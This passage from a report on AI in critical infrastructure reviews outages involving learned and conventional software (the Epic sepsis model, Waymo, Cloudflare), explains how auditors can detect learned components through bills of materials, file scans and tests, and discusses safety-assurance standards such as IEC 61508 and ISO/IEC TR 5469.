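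Version 2 is clearly better, but 74% to 87% of the visits it flags at that setting still don't involve sepsis. The results also exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a standard blood test was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. More than 100 organisations still use the version that did badly in 2021.

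Nobody knows how many patients the first version harmed. It was advisory, and doctors could diagnose sepsis without it, so the harm would depend on how often they waited for an alert that never came.

Driverless taxis are a more visible case. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals. More than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. That figure probably counts stalls rather than separate cars, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the local fleet at about 1,000. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed 40 minutes.

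Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But the cars sent so many requests that its staff couldn't keep up.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a fallback can fail. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and staff can answer 100 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help every 20 minutes, which makes 50 requests a minute. In a blackout, each moving car asks every 5 minutes, so requests jump to 200 a minute and a queue forms. The queue stops growing only when 500 cars are stuck waiting, because the other 500 send just 100 requests a minute. Half the fleet is then blocking the road, although no car has made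 a driving error.

Waymo responded with a software update to help its cars cross such junctions "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reported. The update should shorten queues by reducing the number of requests, but the company will also rely more on decisions made by the cars' software.

The third case is on the borderline between AI and conventional software. On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot, and every few minutes it sends all its machines a new file listing the model's input features (Cloudflare, 2025). After engineers changed some database permissions, the file began to include duplicates and grew from about 60 features to more than 200, the limit programmers had set. This crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic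 software, and visitors got error pages for about three hours.

The conventional code around the learned model failed there before the model could make a prediction. For customers on the older version, the software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots also turned away real people.

### What the failures have in common

| Failure | What failed | Learned? | Condition nobody had prepared for | Fallback |
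| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America, 2003 | Alarm program | No | Two processes writing at once | Backup server inherited the fault |
| NATS, 2023 | Flight-plan program | No | Two places with the same code on one route | Backup stopped too; manual entry was too slow |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Program reading a security file | No | A real value in the 21st field | None; computers restarted and crashed again |
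| AWS, 2025 | Directory automation | No | A long delay during an update | Manual repair |
| Iberia, 2025 | Voltage control | No | A very fast rise in voltage | Manual switching was too slow |
| Epic version 1 | Sepsis score | Yes | Patients and practices at other hospitals | Doctors' own judgement |
| Waymo, 2025 | Remote confirmation of driving decisions | Partly | Dark signals across much of a city | Staff overwhelmed |
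| Cloudflare, 2025 | Code that loads a model's input file | Partly | More than 200 features | None in the new version; wrong scores in the old one |

Almost every organisation in the table had tested its system, but not under the condition that broke it. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases, all with the same wildcard. More than 3,000 navigation points around the world share a code with another, and NATS knew about such duplicates, but they had never before appeared at the places on a route that made its system fail. Epic's model had a broader version of this problem, with no single faulty value to find, because the whole patient population could differ from one hospital to the next. Even with version 2, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta.

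A backup computer helps when the first one breaks, but it does little good if both run the same program on the same data. At FirstEnergy and NATS, the backup failed within minutes of the primary system. Learned models have the same weakness, since two copies will make the same mistake on the same input. To protect against this, a backup needs a different method, such as the hand-written rules that can replace a bank's fraud model.

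A manual fallback uses a different method from the software it replaces, but there are rarely enough people to run it. NATS's typists, Spain's grid operators and Waymo's remote staff could all handle the usual number of problems, but fell behind when everything needed attention at once. Infrastructure operators should therefore test manual fallbacks at full load to find out whether they work.

Simultaneous updates turned small mistakes at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare into worldwide failures. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and lets customers decide when to install them. Cloudflare said in a later post that it now falls back on the last working configuration where it can. Both measures would work as well for a learned model as for conventional software. They have a security drawback, though, because attackers change their methods quickly and a slow update leaves customers exposed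 for longer.

The two kinds of software differed most in how their faults were fixed. CrowdStrike could identify one missing value, correct the count and say that this crash couldn't happen again. Epic had to build a new model with a different method. That took about four years from the first release, and the new model still makes many mistakes.

### What incident counts can show

Five of the eight failures in the table involved no learned component, but the eight are well-known cases with unusually good public accounts, not a random sample. Even a complete list would be weak evidence about safety without some measure of how much work each kind of software does.

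Suppose learned components do 2% of the work and are exactly as reliable as conventional software. The chance that a list of 20 failures contains none from AI is:

0.98²⁰ = 67%

If learned components failed three times as often for the same amount of work, they would cause 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.98), or 5.8%, of failures, and the chance of seeing none in 20 would still be 30%. So a list of 20 failures without AI would not be surprising in either case. Nobody knows what share of the work learned components really do, so incident counts can't show whether AI is more or less reliable than the software it replaces.

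Classifying failures as AI or conventional software is also unreliable. Cloudflare first attributed its outage to a change in database permissions and later described it as "a failed rollout" of a machine-learning classifier. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second would lead someone to count the outage as an AI failure. Amazon's dispute over its coding agent raised a similar problem. Official forms don't help much. The form US utilities use to report major disturbances to the Department of Energy has long had boxes for causes such as weather, equipment failure and operator action, but none for a machine-learning component.

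Databases of AI incidents have the opposite bias, because they collect events that somebody has already connected with AI. The OECD's incident monitor includes a case about a worldwide blackout that, according to El Cronista's *Apagón masivo en todo el mundo*, chatbots had predicted for April 27, 2027. The monitor reasonably classed it as a disinformation hazard, but anyone counting AI-related blackouts would have to remove it. These databases could also easily miss a failure involving an old forecasting model that nobody at the utility calls AI.

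Bad advice from AI models is probably the largest gap in the record of failures. A crash of 8 million computers is easy to notice. But when a model fails to flag a patient with sepsis, the hospital may record a late diagnosis, and when a load forecast is too low, the grid operator may simply buy extra power that afternoon. Neither looks like a software failure. Wong and colleagues could measure the errors of Epic's sepsis model only because the hospitals had kept both the scores and the patients' outcomes. A utility that saves its old forecasts could compare them with actual demand in a few days, but one that overwrites them every hour can't find out how often its model was wrong.

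## How can an auditor tell whether a product contains AI?

Suppose a company that runs wind farms buys a program to forecast how much electricity they will produce. The brochure calls the program "smart" and gives no details. An auditor who wants to know whether it contains a learned component can use five kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. the supplier's answers to a few precise questions
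2. manuals, specifications and bills of materials
3. the files that make up the product
4. the supplier's development records
5. tests of how the product behaves

The auditor won't always need all five. A written answer from the supplier may be enough if the forecast only goes into a monthly report, but a program that adjusts equipment by itself deserves a closer look.

### Questions for the supplier

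"Does it use AI?" is a poor question, because a supplier whose product contains a regression could honestly answer yes or no. It is better to ask about facts that don't depend on the label:

- Did anyone set any of the product's numbers by fitting them to data?
- What data did they use, and where did it come from?
- When did they last refit the product, and does it ever refit itself?
- Does the product send data to a model that runs somewhere else?

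Suppose the supplier replies that its forecaster uses the turbine manufacturer's power curve "with a site correction of 0.93". The auditor should ask where the 0.93 came from. It is a learned component, though a tiny one, if a program chose it by comparing two years of forecasts with the farm's actual output, but not if an engineer calculated it from the spacing of the turbines.

The auditor should put these questions to the engineers who maintain the product. A salesperson may not know the answers, and NERC's interviews showed that even users can be wrong about whether their forecasting tool contains AI. The operator's correspondence with the supplier may also help. If the supplier asked for three years of past output before installing the program, it probably fitted a model to that data.

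Operators have the most leverage before they sign a contract. CISA and its partners advise them to negotiate terms that require vendors to describe AI features explicitly, including where any models are hosted. Vendors should also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The agencies suggest asking whether the product can run without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud, and specifying when the operator can switch AI features off.

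A switch that turns off a product's AI features would also help an auditor. To build one, the supplier has to work out which features use AI. The operator can then turn off only those features to measure how much it depends on them.

### What a bill of materials can include

CycloneDX and SPDX, the two most widely used formats for a software bill of materials (SBOM), can both list learned models among a product's parts. Last December, the standards body Ecma (2025) adopted version 1.7 of CycloneDX, including its entries for machine-learning models, as an official standard.

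A supplier using CycloneDX can label a part as a "machine-learning-model", which CycloneDX defines as a model "based on training data" that can make predictions or decisions. A strict reading of that definition might even include the site correction of 0.93, though few suppliers would think to list it.

CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives an example entry for a fictional text-to-speech program. The entry lists the older model the program came from, a reference to the training data, a word error rate of 3.2% and a warning that the model does much worse in languages other than English. An entry for the wind forecaster could include the same kinds of information, ideally with a warning that the training data contained no storms.

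*SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, notes on the other format by the research group ND-CRANE, describes similar fields. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven large democracies, published a list of what an SBOM for AI should contain. The table matches all three to an auditor's questions.

| Question | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 | G7 list |
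| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a learned model? | Component type "machine-learning-model" | AI package; type of model | System components; model name |
| What data did it learn from? | Datasets | Information about training | Dataset provenance |
| When did it last change? | Version | Version and release time | Model timestamp |
| Does it call an outside model? | Services | Information about application | System data flow |
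| What are its known limits? | Technical limitations | Limitation | Model description |
| Does it act without a person? | No dedicated field in the model card | Autonomy type | Left out |

The last row separates advisory from closed-loop use. The G7 group considered a field for a system's autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may handle autonomy differently, such as through safety requirements. The omission is unfortunate, but a supplier can't always know how each customer uses its product, so the operator has to record its own use.

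An SPDX entry for a model must give a supplier, a version and a release time, but every field specific to AI is optional. The training field, *informationAboutTraining*, is free text. SPDX suggests using it to describe the data, algorithms and techniques, but a supplier could write "trained on proprietary data" and still produce a valid file. A draft of the next version, which SPDX (2026) released for testing in January, extends the format to safety, services, hardware and operations.

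The G7 list isn't mandatory either. In a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson argue that this makes the list hard to treat as a minimum (*Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). Some of its items, such as "security controls", are also too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Friedman and Leiserson call the use of these lists "nascent", although they know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally.

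Ordinary SBOMs are more common, but they can miss a model. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published with partner agencies in July, applies to AI software but adds no fields for it. It also lets suppliers leave out files that aren't code, which arguably include model weights, since those are data. The library that runs the model is code, so it should be listed. An auditor who finds a machine-learning library in an SBOM should ask what the product uses it for.

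### How complete these lists are

The best evidence on how complete AI bills of materials are comes from public models rather than industrial products. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Each model had more than 100 downloads. A tool generated a bill of materials for each model and scored it from 0 to 100. The average score was 54.

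That score is more flattering than it looks, because the tool gives points for things that have little to do with AI:

| Category | Average completeness | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required fields, such as the format version | 100% | 20.0 of 20 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 40% | 8.0 of 20 |
| Basic facts, such as name and licence | 82% | 16.4 of 20 |
| Model documentation | 20% | 5.9 of 30 |
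| Links to outside sources | 68% | 6.8 of 10 |

These add up to about 57, and penalties for missing fields bring the average down to 54. Every bill gets 20 points for having a valid structure, and the section on the model is four-fifths empty. Only 39% of the bills include the name of a training dataset, and the autonomy field is blank in all of them. ND-CRANE's comparison found no match for that field in Hugging Face's model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models, which may be why it is blank.

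*ES-Trace* (2026) identifies a more basic weakness. Tools that generate these bills commonly take their information from model cards, so they repeat what the developer declared. If a supplier forgot or chose not to declare a model, the bill would omit it and could still look complete.

Some newer tools record details of a model's training as it happens. Erfan and colleagues describe one called AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill of materials containing details of the datasets and a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if the file does. An auditor could then use the hash to check that the installed model is the one in the bill. This works only for models whose developers used such a tool, which excludes any forecasting model already in service.

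### Searching the product's files

If the documents are missing or doubtful, the auditor can look for a model in the product itself. The most useful research on this is about phone apps, which are easy to collect in large numbers.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a scanner they built and ran on 46,753 Android apps. It searched each app's code for the names of machine-learning libraries and for terms such as "NeuralNetwork". It also looked for files that had names typical of model files or were in folders called "models", ignoring any file of 8 kilobytes or less. It flagged 1,468 apps, about 3%.

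Sun and colleagues tested the scanner on 219 apps that they knew used machine learning and 219 that didn't. It raised no false alarms but missed 30 of the apps with machine learning, or 14%, because they used libraries that weren't on its list. In a separate check of 100 flagged apps, three had no machine learning. If both samples were representative, about 1,424 of the 1,468 flagged apps used machine learning, and the total, including those the scanner missed, was around 1,650.

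An auditor can't rely on file names to identify AI. Sun and colleagues manually checked 100 apps that use machine learning and found that 24 followed no clear naming convention. The most common ending for a model file was ".bin", which programmers also use for many other kinds of data.

Encryption can also hide a model. A scanner can often recognize an encrypted file because its bytes look almost perfectly random, but it can't tell what the file contains. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so Sun and colleagues also ran the apps and copied models from memory. They report that this worked for 66% of the apps that protected their models. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) relied on experienced developers to search by hand for hidden models in iPhone apps, where encryption posed the same problem.

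This kind of search can cover millions of products. *LLMAID* (2025) reports that another research team used refined detection rules to identify 56,682 AI apps among more than 7 million. There seems to be no comparable scan of industrial controllers, whose software is harder to obtain and often specific to one manufacturer.

### Recovering a model from compiled code

A supplier might not ship a separate model file. Special compilers can turn a neural network into an ordinary program, with its weights mixed in among the machine instructions. Researchers have learned to reverse this, mainly to show how easily someone could steal a model.

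The tool first divides the program into functions and identifies which neural network layer each one performs. It then runs the program on any valid input and monitors the memory to determine how the layers connect. Finally, it extracts the weights and rebuilds the network.

In *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) recovered models from 65 compiled programs in 60 hours with very few errors. One model had more than 100 million weights. The method worked only on x86 chips, the kind in most desktop computers, while many industrial controllers use other types. It also used a learned model to recognise layers, and that model later turned out to be fragile.

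In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that this earlier tool did poorly on programs from different compiler versions. About 58% of the tool's training examples for one compiler also appeared in its test data, so the original results were probably too optimistic.

Li and colleagues' own tool uses an LLM to interpret the code. For 88 compiled programs, it recovered a network nearly identical to the original after correcting some errors. Another eight programs stored their weights at reduced precision to save memory, as models on small devices often do. The networks it recovered from these were only similar to the originals, with an average accuracy of 72%.

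These figures don't measure how often an auditor would detect AI, because the researchers already knew that the programs contained neural networks and were recovering the details. An auditor who examines an unknown program may find nothing. Liu and colleagues also left deliberately disguised code for future work.

The methods are also aimed at neural networks, while much of the machine learning in infrastructure consists of tree ensembles and regressions, which can be harder to recognise in code. A compiled decision tree is a series of ordinary tests that a programmer could have written, such as "if the wind speed is below 7.34 and the direction is below 212.5, return 31.8". Hundreds of such trees, all with oddly precise thresholds, would be good evidence that the software was fitted to data. A regression, however, may be a single line of arithmetic, and a dozen coefficients take up about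 100 bytes, far below the 8-kilobyte minimum in Sun and colleagues' scanner.

An auditor should do this work on a spare device or a copy of the software, never on a live controller. The licence may forbid taking the program apart, which is another reason to settle the auditor's rights in the original contract.

### Development records

The supplier's records are the most direct evidence, because they show where the numbers in the software came from. For a learned component, they should include the training data, the fitting program, test results and a log of each refit. For example, the models behind ERCOT's battery forecasts are retrained every day, so a complete log for a year should contain 365 entries.

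Records can be wrong or incomplete, so the auditor should try to reproduce a recorded result. If the supplier says it fitted a regression to two years of output, the auditor can run the same fit on the same data and compare the coefficients with those in the product. A neural network is harder to reproduce exactly because training usually starts from random weights, so the auditor can instead compare the hash of the installed file with the one in the supplier's log.

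Conventional software also leaves records. A hand-written limit normally has a justification, such as a calculation, a manufacturer's data sheet or an engineer's note. If a supplier says that people wrote every rule but can't explain where 4,000 constants came from, the auditor has good reason to doubt the claim. The supplier of an old product, however, may truly not know because the engineer who chose the constants has retired.

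This step takes more work because the supplier has to cooperate and someone has to understand the material it provides. It may also be impossible if the supplier has gone out of business or bought the component from another company.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

An auditor needs to review a product's documentation as well as test it. Tests can find faults and provide clues, but they can't prove whether a component is learned, for three reasons.

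A model that has stopped learning and adds no randomness is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output. Suppose the wind forecaster takes a wind speed from 0 to 50 metres a second, in steps of 0.1, and a direction in whole degrees. That makes 501 × 360 = 180,360 possible inputs. The supplier could run a neural network on every one, store the answers in a table and delete the network. The table would give the same forecasts, so an auditor could not tell the two apart by testing their outputs. With many more possible inputs, the table would be too big to store, but the supplier could still rewrite the network's arithmetic as plain code.

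In practice, the auditor can test only some of the inputs. Suppose the tests cover wind speeds x₁ to xₙ, and a formula p(x) matches every forecast. Then so does:

q(x) = p(x) + c × (x − x₁) × (x − x₂) × … × (x − xₙ)

The added part is zero at every tested speed, whatever the value of *c*, but any nonzero *c* changes the forecast at every other speed. Infinitely many different formulas would therefore pass every test. An engineer could have written one of them, and a fitting procedure could have produced another.

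The last reason is that "learned" describes how a program's numbers were chosen, which the finished code may not show. The town's water-demand formula was 12 + 0.4 × temperature, and a program found both numbers from past records. An engineer who guessed 12 and 0.4 would have written an identical formula, so an auditor who read every line of the finished program couldn't tell whether the numbers were learned or guessed. The auditor would need documentation of how they were chosen, or someone who remembers.

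### A wind forecaster in a storm

Tests can still make one explanation much more likely than another, especially with inputs far outside the normal range. Suppose the wind farm can produce up to 100 MW. Its turbines reach full power at 12 metres a second and shut down above 25 to protect themselves. The supplier has two years of records in which the wind never exceeded 22 metres a second. The table shows what four kinds of forecaster might predict, in megawatts:

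| Forecaster | 8 m/s | 20 m/s | 40 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical turbine curve | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Tree ensemble | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| Linear fit: −10 + 5.5 × speed | 34 | 100 | 210 |
| Neural network | 30 | 99 | Almost anything, such as 163 or −40 |

The four give nearly the same answers at 8 and 20 metres a second, but different ones at 40. The physical curve gives zero because an engineer included the shutdown speed. The tree ensemble's highest threshold for wind speed might be 19, so it would give the same answer at 40 as at 20. The linear fit keeps rising and predicts more than twice what the farm can produce. The training data doesn't determine the neural network's output at 40, so two networks trained on the same records might give completely different answers.

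A result of 98 MW would therefore suggest a tree ensemble but wouldn't prove it. A conventional program could give the same result if its programmer had typed in the manufacturer's curve only up to 20 metres a second and told it to reuse the last value for anything higher. Conversely, a tree ensemble trained on records that included storms might correctly predict zero.

Good engineering can hide the difference entirely. Many suppliers would put a few hand-written limits around the model:

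- If the wind speed is above 25, return 0.
- If the forecast is below 0, return 0.
- If the forecast is above 100, return 100.

With this wrapper, all four programs output zero at 40 metres a second, so the test measures the wrapper rather than the model inside it.

A strange answer is therefore much more informative than a sensible one. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the forecaster is learned. Suppose also that 95% of hand-written forecasters and 60% of learned ones return zero at 40 metres a second, while 2% of hand-written ones and 25% of learned ones repeat a value close to full power. These figures are invented. The chance that the forecaster is learned becomes:

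- after an answer of zero: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) = 39%
- after an answer of 98 MW: 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.02) = 93%

The sensible answer hardly changes the auditor's mind.

To keep the wrapper from affecting the result, the auditor can test with inputs inside the normal range. If the wind speed is raised from 8 to 9 metres a second in steps of 0.01, the forecast from a physical curve usually rises smoothly, while the forecast from a tree ensemble tends to stay flat and then jump at irregular points. The auditor can also change an input that should make no physical difference, such as the day of the week. If the forecast changes, the program may be using a pattern learned from past data.

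An auditor can also repeat the same inputs a month later. This will often show whether the program has changed, but not whether the cause was a refitted model or an ordinary update. Disconnecting a spare copy from the internet will show whether the product needs an outside service, and the supplier can then say whether that service is a model.

### Claims of AI that isn't there

Suppliers can also make the opposite error, claiming AI they don't have. US regulators have brought several such cases, none of them about a utility.

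In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about AI. One of them, Delphia, had advertised that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting successful companies. Delphia admitted during a 2021 inspection that it had never used the data this way or built an algorithm to do so, but it kept making similar claims. An auditor who asked what data the product had learned from would have found the same problem.

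In other cases, people did some or all of the work attributed to AI. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders needed help from a person. For a time, Presto also failed to disclose that another company supplied the speech recognition. Three months later, prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. They allege that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

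Either arrangement would have been hard to detect with outside tests, because the customer gets the burger or the shoes whether software or a person handles the order. An infrastructure operator, though, would need to know the difference. If a "fully automated" monitoring service relies on 200 people in a call centre, it may fail when they can't get to work, and the operator's fallback has to cover that.

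A product can also contain real AI that does less than the supplier promises. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, accused the security company Evolv of exaggerating how well its AI-powered scanners found weapons and ignored harmless items in schools. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

Exaggerated claims about AI are easier to investigate than undeclared models, because investigators can compare a public claim with the company's records. Enforcement cases are therefore weak evidence of which problem is more common, and an auditor should check products whose suppliers never mention AI as well as those that advertise it.

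### Secrets, sub-suppliers and updates

Suppliers often treat their models and data as trade secrets. The auditor can usually work around this, because they don't need to see the weights to learn that a model exists, what kind of data it came from and when it last changed. A supplier that won't tell its customer more might still let an independent inspector look under a confidentiality agreement. CISA's SBOM guidance asks suppliers to state whether they don't know missing information or are withholding it, so the auditor can tell whether the supplier has it.

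An answer of "unknown" is harder to deal with, and it is likely when a product contains parts from several companies. Suppose information about a model must pass through three handovers between its maker and the operator. If each handover succeeds 80% of the time, the operator hears about the model only about 51% of the time (0.8³). CISA's guidance says an SBOM should include every component, however deeply nested, but the final supplier can list only what it can find out. The guidance also suggests analysing the compiled program to look for components missing from the SBOM.

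An auditor's correct answer can go out of date when the product is updated. A forecasting program with no learned component in January might get one in June, in a routine update that also fixes a security flaw. CISA wants a new SBOM with every version, which would let the operator compare the old and new lists automatically. The agency acknowledges that, for an online service that changes several times a day, so many lists could overwhelm both the supplier and the operator. A supplier can also change the model behind its service without changing anything on the operator's computers.

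CISA and its partners warn that when vendors aren't transparent, their products could contain hidden functions that connect to outside systems or change normal engineering work. An operator could reduce this risk by requiring notice before any update that adds, replaces or refits a model, and by testing the update on a spare machine first. Refusing all updates would be a mistake, because old software accumulates known security flaws.

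### A record for each function

The operator should record the results in a form that the next auditor can check. One page per function is enough. The page should cover the function and not just the product, because a product may perform several functions or only part of one. The example below is for the wind forecast, with invented details.

| Entry | Example | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function and owner | Day-ahead wind forecast; control room manager | Operator's own records |
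| Product and version | Forecaster 4.2; file hash stored | Installed copy |
| Suppliers | Main supplier; weather data from a second company | Contract |
| Fitted to data? | Yes, boosted trees | Supplier's engineer; library found in the files |
| Training data | Farm output, 2023 to 2025; no wind above 22 m/s | Development records |
| Last refit | October 3, 2026; not automatic | Refit log |
| Outside models | Unknown for the weather data | Supplier has asked its sub-supplier |
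| Hand-written limits | 0 to 100 MW; zero above 25 m/s | Manual; test at 40 m/s |
| What happens to the output | Staff review it before scheduling power | Observation in the control room |
| Fallback | Manufacturer's power curve and a public weather forecast | Procedure |
| Last time without it | May 12, 2026, for six hours; average error rose from 8% to 13% | Test report |
| Next check | Any update or refit, or after 12 months | Contract and calendar |

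The evidence column lets readers distinguish a salesperson's assurance from stronger evidence, such as a refit log. Auditors should leave "unknown" in place until somebody finds the answer, because a later reader could easily mistake a blank for "no".

The first seven entries mostly concern whether AI is present, and the supplier can help with nearly all of them. The operator needs its own observations for three entries: how staff use the output, what the fallback is, and when the function last ran without the product. An operator that can't fully audit every product could fill in those three first. A function that ran acceptably for a day on its fallback can wait for a closer look. One that nobody has dared to switch off should be examined first, whether or not its supplier mentions AI.

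## What does a learned component change for safety assurance?

After an auditor finds a learned component, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Safety assurance is the work of gathering evidence for that decision. The requirements are strictest for safety functions, which prevent physical harm, for example by tripping a breaker or shutting a valve. Engineers can't get several kinds of evidence they normally rely on when a component is learned, so they usually keep it out of the safety function and let simpler software overrule it.

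### How engineers assure conventional software

Chlorine kills germs in drinking water, but too much of it is harmful. Engineers at a waterworks might therefore require the dosing valve to close if the outgoing water contains more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, unless the system is in maintenance mode.

Engineers number each requirement and link it to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. These links show whether any requirement lacks code or any code lacks a requirement. A second engineer then reads the code to check that it meets the requirement.

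Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. The valve program makes one decision, which depends on two conditions. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), calls for tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough here:

- 4.5 milligrams, normal mode: the valve closes.
- 3.5 milligrams, normal mode: the valve stays open, so the chlorine level matters.
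- 4.5 milligrams, maintenance mode: the valve stays open, so the mode matters.

The amount of evidence needed depends on what could go wrong. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets one range of failure probabilities for functions that act no more than once a year and another for functions in frequent or constant use.

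| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or constant use | What tests should cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Every subroutine |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Every statement |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Every branch |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Every condition (MC/DC) |

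Engineers can calculate hardware failure probabilities from records of how often parts wear out. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard mostly calls for stricter methods at higher levels and doesn't require anyone to measure the software's failure rate.

### What fitted weights take away

If a supplier replaces the valve rule with a neural network trained on 50,000 past readings, each labelled "leave open" or "close", the limit of 4 milligrams no longer appears anywhere in the program. The limit is also missing from the training data if the waterworks never recorded a reading above 3.5.

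ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from two international standards bodies, explains that this is a problem because the choice of training data takes the place of a written specification, so engineers have no individual statements to trace. A reviewer can read all of the network's weights without finding a particular one that makes it close the valve. India adopted the report's text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

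It is also harder to correct one behaviour of a learned component without changing others. Engineers normally design each protection so that it doesn't interfere with the others, then test it separately. If they retrain the network with 500 more examples of high chlorine, its behaviour at normal levels may change too. They would have to repeat every test, including those for behaviour they didn't mean to change.

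Structural coverage means almost nothing for a learned component. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Tests can also reach every branch of a tree ensemble, but no requirement specifies what any one branch should do, so reaching it proves little.

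Some conventional evidence still applies to a learned component. The code that multiplies the weights is ordinary software, and engineers can review and test it as usual. They can also check the data, hold some back for testing, and confirm that the installed network gives the same answers as the one they trained. That last check is necessary because networks are usually trained on powerful computers but may then run on a small chip with less precise arithmetic.

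The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this kind of work learning assurance. It wants developers to document where the data came from, show that the data cover the intended operating conditions, and put a numerical bound on how much worse the model could do on new inputs than on its training data.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with a real product, a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of a slower calculation. Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, built it. Aviation software is graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The network is level D. Collins described the conditions it was designed for, its training data and its test results, and the FAA accepted a method for showing that it complies with the rules. This shows that a regulator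 can approve a neural network, at least when a pilot can ignore its advice.

### How much can testing show?

Testing might seem to solve the problem, because it works on any program. Suppose the valve controller passes *n* realistic, independent tests without a failure. If its true chance of failing is *p*, the chance of that many passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of about:

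p = 3 / n

It takes about 3,000 failure-free tests to show that the controller fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the upper limit for SIL 3. A single failure raises the number to about 4,740. The tests also have to be independent, and 3,000 readings from one storm are closer to one test than to 3,000.

For functions in constant use, the same formula applies to hours of operation. Showing fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours, the easiest target in the table, takes 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous operation. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing that would take three billion hours, or 34 years with ten thousand identical units running day and night.

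Two papers from 1993 set out this limit for conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli also showed that adding a second program as a backup does not avoid it. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together only once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent, but showing that they are independent would take about as much testing as showing the combined failure rate directly.

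Littlewood and Strigini give a rule of thumb in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours.

Testing therefore has the same limit for a learned model as for a hand-written rule. But an engineer can also read the valve rule, trace it to its purpose and see that it has no other branches. Without that evidence, the safety argument for the network has to rely more on testing, even though testing provides no stronger evidence for the network than for the rule.

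The value of that other evidence is open to question. Nobody has shown that MC/DC or careful tracing reduces software failures to one in a billion hours, and the failures at NATS and CrowdStrike occurred in conventional programs that their makers had tested. The argument is much stronger for something as small as the valve rule, which an engineer can check completely, than for a million lines of conventional code.

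### Where the standards stand

TR 5469 sorts AI by how close it comes to a safety function. The table adds examples from a waterworks:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | In the safety system, can make automatic decisions | A network closes the chlorine valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | A model checks the valve's sensor for faults |
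| B1 and B2 | Used only during development | An LLM writes the valve rule |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it | A model sets the normal chlorine dose |
| D | Outside it and isolated from it | A chatbot answers customers' emails |

The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs extra methods, such as checks on the training data. The experts knew of no adequate methods for Class III, so the scheme accepts Class III technology only at level D. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. The scheme requires models at levels A1 to C to finish learning before installation, which rules out models that keep adapting while they run.

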